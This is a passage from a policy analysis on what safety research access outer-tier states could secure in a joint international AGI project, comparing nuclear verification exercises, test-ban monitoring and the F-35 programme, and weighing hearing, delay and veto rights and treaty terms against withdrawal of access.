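According to *Information barriers and authentication*, such an instrument must keep classified information from the inspectors and give them good reason to believe that its output is true. These conditions conflict, because the less the instrument reveals, the less the inspectors can use its output to check that it works. A host that built the instrument alone could have rigged it to show a pass regardless of what it measured.

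That is why the two countries designed it together. Norwegian scientists knew what every part was for because they had helped to choose it. Both countries built a prototype from the joint design, using ordinary commercial components that inspectors could examine. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any component, and they could then take the original apart.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a component, and the inspectors choose one at random to put in the machine and dismantle the other nine. If the host has tampered with two or more copies, at least one will be among the nine. If it has tampered with only one, that copy has a one in ten chance of ending up in the machine. The inspectors would therefore catch the host at least nine times out of ten, provided they can recognise tampering. Visitors to a joint project could choose processors for a secure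 enclave in the same way, although a hidden change to a modern chip is much harder to find than one to a simple circuit board.

### What happened in the exercises

The two countries tested the instrument in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches, wrote on numbered notepads and used equipment the host supplied. They sealed rooms and containers with tags that had glitter glued to them. The glitter's random pattern would be very hard to copy, so the inspectors could photograph each seal and later check that nobody had swapped it.

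The light was green all four times. The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process. But they had not checked whether the host had tampered with the equipment, because that was outside the scope of the exercise. They also couldn't confirm that the object had been a weapon of the declared type at the start, which specialists call the "initialization problem". An outer-tier state would face a similar problem. An unbroken record could show that the visitors had tested the same model all month, but not that it was the model the project relied on.

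A later exercise, in December 2010, went worse. This time Norwegians inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the hosts were told to put security first and help only when asked. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors received no plans of the building and couldn't learn how the containers were made. The hosts' vague descriptions caused misunderstandings about what the facility was for. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture and couldn't work out a suitable way to use the radiation detector.

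The host followed its instructions, but the visit still failed as an inspection. The two countries concluded that both sides need to agree on detailed procedures and definitions well in advance, and that inspectors will probably need several visits. A single guided tour of a joint project, with security officers deciding on the spot what to show, would probably satisfy nobody.

Hosts and inspectors became friendlier during the 2009 exercise. This helped them cooperate, but the 2015 paper warns that inspectors can mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the inspection. It recommends an inspection that would give high confidence even if the two sides distrusted each other. Evaluators embedded with the engineers for months would have to guard against the same mistake.

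By 2015 the instrument could measure real plutonium in a laboratory and determine whether the ratio of two of its isotopes exceeded an agreed level, but the two countries still called it a research tool. Reistad, Syed and colleagues were still studying its method in 2019 (*Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*). The exercises are good evidence that a state can help design an inspection of technology it isn't allowed to possess, but much weaker evidence that such an inspection would work on real weapons.

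An information barrier also requires an agreed way to recognise what inspectors are checking for. Weapons-grade plutonium has a known signature, but nobody has found a comparable signature of a safe model. A barrier could show visitors whether a model's score on a secret test was above a threshold, but not whether they had chosen the right test, and it would withhold the transcripts that might help them design a better one. It therefore suits narrow checks, such as whether two sets of weights are identical, better than an open-ended search for danger.

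### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes almost the opposite approach, with a monitoring system that collects evidence far from any weapons site. The system is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect ground vibrations, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the raw recordings and its own analysis with all states that have signed the treaty.

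A small state with no seismometers of its own can therefore study the same recordings as the United States. Its scientists can analyse them with free software from Vienna and disagree with the official analysis, which they could not easily do if they only received a summary from a more powerful ally. The system's data have also been good enough to detect all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017.

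Detecting an explosion doesn't always prove that it was nuclear. About two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. After the 2009 test, stations recorded the tremor clearly but found no radioactive trace. The test-ban treaty leaves it to the states, not its data centre in Vienna, to judge what an event was. A small state without specialists would probably adopt a larger state's opinion, even though it had all the data.

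The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspections of a suspected site, but only once the treaty is in force and at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote for one. No inspection can take place yet, because the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring system already operates on a provisional basis.

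Countries usually operate the monitoring stations on their own territory, so the flow of data depends partly on their goodwill. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations stopped sending data for a time. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. Stations elsewhere still worked, and a large explosion would have been difficult to hide from all of them.

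An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the host cooperates, but an AI model can acquire a dangerous ability without any sign outside the data centre. Almost all the evidence about a joint project's models would therefore have to come from the project. A treaty could still copy the rule that everyone receives the same raw data. The project could send every outer-tier state the same incident records and test results at the same time, and let each draw its own conclusions.

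### The F-35's source code

The F-35 is the only one of the four cases in which the partners helped pay to develop the technology. Britain contributed about 2 billion dollars and was the only partner in the highest tier below the United States, but it still had to fight for access to the aircraft's software. British officials feared that without the source code they would need American help whenever they wanted to modify or upgrade their own aircraft.

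In March 2006 the British defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology to operate it independently. That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft in a way that preserved Britain's "operational sovereignty". Britain signed the next stage of the agreement in December.

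The promise turned out not to include the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive it. The United States would instead develop the software at an American facility and distribute the upgrades to everyone.

The partners did receive manufacturing work and places in the programme's office, and some gained a way to adapt the aircraft without altering its core software. The F-35 uses files of "mission data" to recognise threats such as enemy radars. Britain and Australia prepare theirs at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida, and Norway and Italy have another. Similarly, a joint AGI project could let outer-tier states fine-tune a model on the project's computers without ever showing them how it trained the model.

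Even a paying partner could be removed from the F-35 programme. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey because it had bought a Russian air defence system, which American officials said could expose the aircraft's secrets. Turkey had contributed to the F-35's development and its companies made parts for it, but it received none of the aircraft it had ordered.

The F-35 partners wanted the source code mainly to use and change the aircraft, whereas safety researchers might need to examine a model without changing the version in use. A joint project could therefore grant safety research access that the United States would have refused those partners. However, the term "operational sovereignty" left open which materials Britain would receive. A promise of "full safety access" could leave an outer-tier state with the same problem unless the treaty listed the models, records and operations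 it covered.

### The four arrangements compared

None of the four arrangements gave both deep access and a secure right to it. Britain examined Huawei's code, but through an arrangement that depended on the company. The test-ban treaty promises equal access to data that reveal much less than code does. Britain's power over Huawei came mainly from its control of its own phone networks rather than from its access to the code.

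| | Depth of access | Independence of the instrument | Security of the right | Power to act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Deep: source code, though at first incomplete and hard to match to the equipment in use | Fairly high: cleared staff with their own tools, but Huawei owned the centre | Weak: an arrangement with the company, which foreign sanctions could disrupt | Strong: Britain could demand repairs or remove the equipment |
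| UK-Norway Initiative | Very narrow: a red or green light, plus supervised visits | High in design, because both sides built it; unproven in use, because nobody checked for tampering | None beyond the agreed exercises | None: the treaty and the warhead were imaginary |
| Test-ban monitoring | Broad but distant: raw data from sensors, without entry to test sites | High: stations in many countries, though each host can interrupt its own | Moderate: equal access for signatories, under a treaty not yet in force | Weak: a state can publish or protest, but can't yet call for an inspection |
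| F-35 programme | Shallow: mission data, without the core source code | Low: partners work with American software at an American base | Conditional: the United States removed Turkey | Moderate for a large buyer, which can threaten to cancel its order |

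## Does access let a state change what the project does?

An outer-tier state would have no direct control over a joint project, unlike Britain, which could remove Huawei's equipment from its own phone networks. If the state's scientists found a serious fault a week before a release, what happened next would depend on its treaty rights and on what the project still needed from it. No government has signed such a treaty, so the best guides are draft plans and older bodies with similar powers.

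### Five rights that could follow a finding

At a minimum, a treaty could offer a hearing. The scientists would present their finding to the project's leaders, who could then do as they liked. This would demand little of the project, and it would be enough if the project's own staff had missed a fault and wanted to fix it. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways American cities involved poor residents in planning. She called consultation alone "tokenism" because residents could speak but couldn't make anyone act. A host could also make a hearing useless by holding it after the decision, so the treaty could require one at least two weeks before any vote or release.

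A right to a reasoned answer would require the project to state in writing whether it accepted the state's finding, and why. The US Department of Energy has a similar duty at its nuclear weapons facilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes safeguards for an AGI project led by the US government, the department must give an independent safety board access and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them. The state would gain a record of who rejected its warning, and an official who has to sign a refusal may think harder before refusing.

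But a state may not understand the project's answer well enough to challenge it. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Black residents pointed out that the city planned four for the white district and only two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical explanation about costs and available land. Most residents didn't understand it, and they endorsed the plan. A state with two AI specialists could easily end up in the same position. It would help if the project had to hand over the evidence behind its answer and a shared evaluator could reply on the state's behalf. A state could also abuse the right to an answer by sending hundreds of trivial findings, so the treaty might limit it to serious ones.

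A state could also have the right to present its finding and the project's answer to all the members. This would mainly help members that have votes but no scientists of their own. The state's scientists should write the text themselves, because the project might try to circulate a softened summary. The host could move dangerous details to an annex for cleared readers, but not change the conclusion. To stop a state from presenting a weak finding just before a vote, the treaty could set a deadline for submissions, with an exception for urgent dangers.

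A right to delay would let a state hold up a training run or a release for perhaps 60 days while its scientists finished their tests. Undecided members would gain time to read the results. The original Intelsat had a similar rule. Forethought reports that fourteen important kinds of decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percent from other members, which meant some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could hold up a launch for two months but couldn't stop one that those three supported. Members took most decisions unanimously, so the rule may have mattered mainly as a reason to compromise.

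*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests a quicker kind of delay. Any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme danger could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Visiting scientists could have the same power. Several states could abuse it by taking turns, and three 60-day delays would use up a six-month lead over a rival. It would be better to require new evidence for each delay and cap the total than to allow only one delay per model, which a state friendly to the project could use up on a trivial complaint.

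The strongest right is to block a run or a release until the project has dealt with the finding. The most cautious states would gain most from this right, and they could also abuse it most, by demanding money or technology in return for their consent. Existing proposals tend to give this power to parties other than the outer-tier states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which members of an executive council, initially the United States and China, can veto the decisions of its technical body. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would let a board of technical experts halt development, restrict the board as far as possible to technical safety, and perhaps require a supermajority to resume training after a pause. An outer-tier state's right to block would need similar limits. For example, it might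 apply only when a model crossed a danger threshold that the members had agreed in advance.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when states fail to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with built-in devices that enforce international rules. If every approving state must sign a change to the rules, any of them can veto an abusive rule. Any of them can also veto a new safety rule, so the most risk-tolerant state decides how cautious everyone is.

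In Aarne and Petrie's simplest design, each set of rules expires after a set period, such as three months, unless a majority of the approving states extends it, so no single state can shut everything down by refusing to sign. A joint project could make permission to run a model expire in the same way. A state with an adverse finding would have no veto, but it would know the date by which the project needed a majority. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a real say without adding dozens of vetoes.

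### Counting the votes in the Intelsat plan

A right to address the members gives a state little influence if one member can outvote the rest. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 percent between them. States in good standing would share 10 percent, and other buyers could purchase the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

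If all the equity carried votes, the founders together would hold 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision. Everyone else would hold 33 percent, just short of what they would need to block one. The margin is a third of a percentage point, so a single small founder could change the result. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have about 1.9 percent. If one of them voted no, the other founders would have 65.1 percent and would need about 1.5 points from outside. An outer-tier coalition that held together could then stop the decision, so its scientists would have to convince one small founder rather than the United States.

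In practice, some of the equity would carry no votes. Companies that buy shares don't get any, and the plan leaves unclear whether the reserved 10 percent does. If the two-thirds rule counts only shares that can vote, the American share rises as the others drop out:

| Who can vote | United States | Other founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with states buying the whole 23% | 52% | 15% | 33% |
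| States buy the whole 23%, but the reserved 10% has no vote | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% has votes | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% has no vote | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |

If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, whether or not the reserved shares counted. The same would be true at the start, because the project would sell that equity in stages and unsold shares presumably can't vote. Forethought's summary of the plan says the United States would also need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty text leaves that condition out. The omission is probably a mistake in an unfinished document, but as written, the treaty would let the United States decide alone when to deploy a model, which states were in good standing and how to amend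 the treaty.

The rule could instead mean two-thirds of all equity, including shares without votes. In that case, if only the founders can vote, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. A treaty would have to specify which shares count.

The list of major decisions also omits some that matter for safety. It includes deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting or pausing a training run. A "responsible scaling policy", which needs two-thirds of the votes, might cover training, but the draft doesn't describe its contents. The draft also doesn't define deployment, so the project could claim that using a model internally needs no special vote.

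Most states in good standing would not have a seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get one. If 150 states shared the reserved equity, each would get about 0.03 percent from the half that the plan splits equally. A state could try to buy a seat. One percent of the 6.6-billion-dollar training run that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028 is 66 million dollars, which many small states could afford. But MacAskill expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and one percent of that is 10 billion dollars.

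### What could a state use instead of votes?

A state that can't outvote the project may still have something the project wants. MacAskill lists threats that American allies could make to get an international project started. They could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it or build a rival. An outer-tier state would have given up some of these by joining:

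| Source of pressure | Who has it | What remains after the state stops training |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any state whose scientists may report | Nearly all of it, while access lasts |
| Markets | Large economies, or small ones acting together | Much of it, until the economy depends on the project's AI |
| Chips and equipment | A few supplier states | Much of it at first, less once the project has enough chips |
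| Data centre sites and electricity | States that host the machines | All of it, while the machines are there |
| Funding | States that pay in instalments | Only the payments still to come |
| The threat to leave and train a rival | States with computers and skilled staff | Less each year, unless the state maintains both |

Publicity is the only source of pressure that safety research access directly strengthens, and it works only if other people respond to it. A report that the project's monitoring is weak might worry American voters, investors or one of the smaller founders. If none of them cares, the state has to rely on its other sources of pressure.

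The states with the most physical power would mostly be founders. Under MacAskill's plan they would host the data centres and hold the shutdown switches, and if the encryption worked, nobody could read the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed. A founder with 2 percent of the votes might therefore be able to do more with a switch than with its vote, although the plan doesn't say whether one founder could use the switches alone. Hosting a data centre could give an outer-tier state some of this power, but the plan doesn't offer it one.

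A state's threat to leave is much weaker if it can't train a rival system. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system, realised that their technology wasn't good enough, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. They did better by negotiating as a bloc. An outer-tier state that had dismantled its computing clusters would be in a similar position after a few years. By then the project might also have grown much stronger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single state that had signed up to it.

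Outer-tier states still have some power as a group. The project depends on other countries not training rival models or stealing its weights, and MacAskill wants non-members to benefit so that they have less reason to do either. He also argues that threats need not be very credible if the states aren't asking for much. That helps a state that wants inspections and written answers, which are easy for the project to provide, but it helps much less if the state wants to stop a release.

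### Would access only look like oversight?

Critics of auditing have an argument that applies well to an outer-tier state with access but no decision rights:

1. A finding makes the project safer only if someone with power over training or release acts on it.
2. The developing members will sometimes want to go ahead despite a serious finding, because stopping would cost them time or money.
3. A state without decision rights can't make them stop.
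4. The project can still cite the state's inspections as proof of oversight, so other people will worry less than they should.

If all four claims are true, access leaves the danger in place and reduces the pressure to deal with it. The state might then do better to refuse the invitation.

Research on audits gives this argument some support. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and Ojewale, 2024) looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability people wanted from them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) mentions one that did, in which Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data. An outer-tier state could not impose a fine.

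This false reassurance is called audit-washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines auditing standards for software that analyses DNA evidence, explains how a poor audit can lend credibility to an inadequate system. It cites audits of hiring software in New York that could satisfy the city's law while giving an incomplete picture of the software's bias. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, from ICLR Blogposts, argues more broadly that today's fairness audits are "legitimation theater" and risk creating a false sense that the problem is solved.

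The atomic bomb project is an older example. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the President on nuclear matters, but the physicists were not full members and their advice was not binding. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, officials created the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and starting an arms race. Many scientists on the project disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan and said so in a report and a petition, but the United States still used it.

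Still, the argument has weak points. A finding can make the state safer even if the project ignores it, as when Britain's cybersecurity agency issued advice based on UK AISI's tests. The claim about false reassurance also depends on secrecy, because the project can hardly cite a failed inspection as proof of safety if the scientists may publish their verdict. And the New York audits may have failed because the standard was poor, which decision rights would not fix. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) says that current approaches to AI auditing can do active harm, but also that external audits are better than internal ones, and it calls for credible standards.

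By definition, a state with only research access can't make the project stop, but it may still change the decision by persuading people who can. The project's staff won't all agree, and a good finding may help the more cautious ones win the argument. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government testers found problems that companies fixed before release. Even Arnstein's essay describes a case in which consultation worked. Local shopkeepers in Denver overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two groups agreed to set up credit institutions instead. These planners already wanted to help the residents, and the consultation taught them how. A project that wanted to release its model on time would be harder to persuade.

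An outer-tier state's findings can also help sympathetic members. A founder that already had doubts about a release might not want to oppose the United States without evidence, which the findings could supply. Under MacAskill's plan, four founders could block a major decision if the final treaty kept the founders' condition. If the treaty dropped the condition and companies bought most of the spare equity, sympathetic founders couldn't block anything.

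Inspection may also deter the project from hiding faults. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. Suppose a fault costs 50 million dollars to repair, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding it if the project hides it. On cost alone, the project should repair it only if getting caught would cost more than about 167 million dollars (50 million divided by 0.3). If the inspectors' chance rose to 60 percent, that threshold would fall to about 83 million. An embarrassing report might not cost that much, but a two-month delay to an important release easily could. Decision rights can therefore strengthen the deterrent by raising the cost of getting caught, in addition to the higher chance of detection that comes with better access.

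Access without decision rights can therefore help when the repair takes little time or money, when a powerful member already has doubts, or when the project fears publicity. It is least likely to work when the right response is to stop for several months and the United States doesn't want to. In those cases, the state would need at least a right to delay.

### The developing members' case against vetoes

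The developing members could accept all of this and still refuse to give anyone a veto. The more states hold a veto, the more likely a mistaken block becomes. If 30 states each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly blocking a sound model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 79 percent (1 − 0.95^30). If a block needed five states, the chance would fall below 2 percent. Both figures assume that the states judge independently. If they all relied on one evaluator, a single mistaken report could persuade five of them.

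They would also worry about hold-up, in which a state threatens a veto to get something unrelated. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse version, in which a state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to approve updates for everyone else's, causing those chips to lock. Similarly, an outer-tier state that had secretly started training again would have a strong reason to claim it had found safety problems in the project's models. Requiring written evidence and several sponsors would help against both kinds of abuse.

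Delaying a new model can itself be dangerous if that model is safer than the one already in use. A treaty could exempt updates that only add safeguards. It could also treat training and use separately. Aarne and Petrie think a veto over the whole AI industry might be more acceptable if it covered research and development but not the chips that run existing systems. Hospitals could then keep using the current model while the members argued about training the next one.

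The most serious objection to a long pause is that a rival outside the project, if it is only six months behind, could get ahead with fewer safeguards, and everyone might be worse off. But a joint project is supposed to have no close rivals. If the developing members say they can't spare 60 days, they are admitting that the monopoly has failed, and the outer-tier states may fairly ask why they gave up training.

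Claims about rivals also need checking. Several scientists from the wartime bomb project came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. A joint AGI project could require any member that opposes a delay because of a rival to show its evidence to cleared representatives of the other members, including at least one from the outer tier. Intelligence agencies would dislike this. As a compromise, the project could grant short delays regardless of rivals and consider the intelligence only when a state asks for a longer one.

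A delay of about 60 days that requires written evidence and several sponsors seems to be the most that developing members could reasonably accept from states outside the project's core. This limit would address most of the worry about hold-up, because members would have little reason to make a large concession to avoid a two-month delay. It would not stop a determined member from releasing a dangerous model once the delay ended.

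### Terms that would make access hard to withdraw

These rights would be worth little if the project could end access after an unwelcome finding. In 2026 American restrictions stalled European access to a model even after the company had agreed to provide it. A treaty would therefore have to bind the governments as well as the project. Each developing member could pass a law that exempts inspections, including those of future models, from its export controls. It should do so before the outer-tier states give up anything.

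The treaty could also penalise withdrawal automatically, without a vote. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and concludes that automatic consequences work better than discretionary ones. It also claims that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to constrain motivated actors. That claim seems too broad, since companies have fixed faults after voluntary tests, but a voluntary framework is unlikely to constrain a government that has just shut out the inspectors.

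The treaty could automatically bar the project from releasing a model, or using it widely internally, unless the evaluators certify that they received the access the treaty lists. They would certify only the access, not the model's safety, so the rule wouldn't amount to a veto. An evaluator could still misuse the rule by refusing to sign. An independent panel could settle such disputes within ten days, because whether the evaluators received the listed checkpoints is a fairly simple question of fact.

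The treaty could provide that if the project withholds access for more than 30 days, the state's promise not to train lapses until access resumes. This would put pressure on the project only if the state could actually start training again. MacAskill's draft would help, because a state could keep its engineers in practice by training models below the draft's computing threshold. However, the draft also lets the project change that threshold, which the treaty should allow only with the outer tier's consent.

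The host will sometimes have good reason to exclude an individual scientist, for instance if it suspects them of spying. It could have the right to do so at once, while the scientist's state could send a replacement within two weeks. Suspending a whole state's access should be much harder and require a decision by people who don't work for the project. The same people, rather than the voting members, should decide whether a state has lost its good standing.

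Physical arrangements could partly protect access. The plan puts half of the project's computing power outside the United States, so evaluators could work at a site in another founding country. If the division of the weights worked as intended, six founders could decrypt them without American help. The treaty could let those founders open a model for inspection if the United States withdrew access. The United States might well refuse such a clause, and the encryption may be impractical.

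The access terms would also have to survive renegotiation. MacAskill's draft is an interim agreement, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The original Intelsat agreement made a similar promise, and its permanent successor capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent. The parties had expected American technological dominance to decline by then. With AGI, that dominance could grow instead, and outer-tier states might have much less to offer when they renegotiate. The treaty could require the consent of most outer-tier states to weaken the access terms, even in the permanent agreement.

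A project that had built AGI and no longer needed other countries could break any of these promises. The outer-tier states will probably have the most bargaining power just before they join, so they should give up training in stages. In the first stage, they could pause their largest training runs while their scientists tested one of the project's unreleased models under the agreed terms. They would dismantle their clusters only after the project had provided everything on the list and answered the first unwelcome report.
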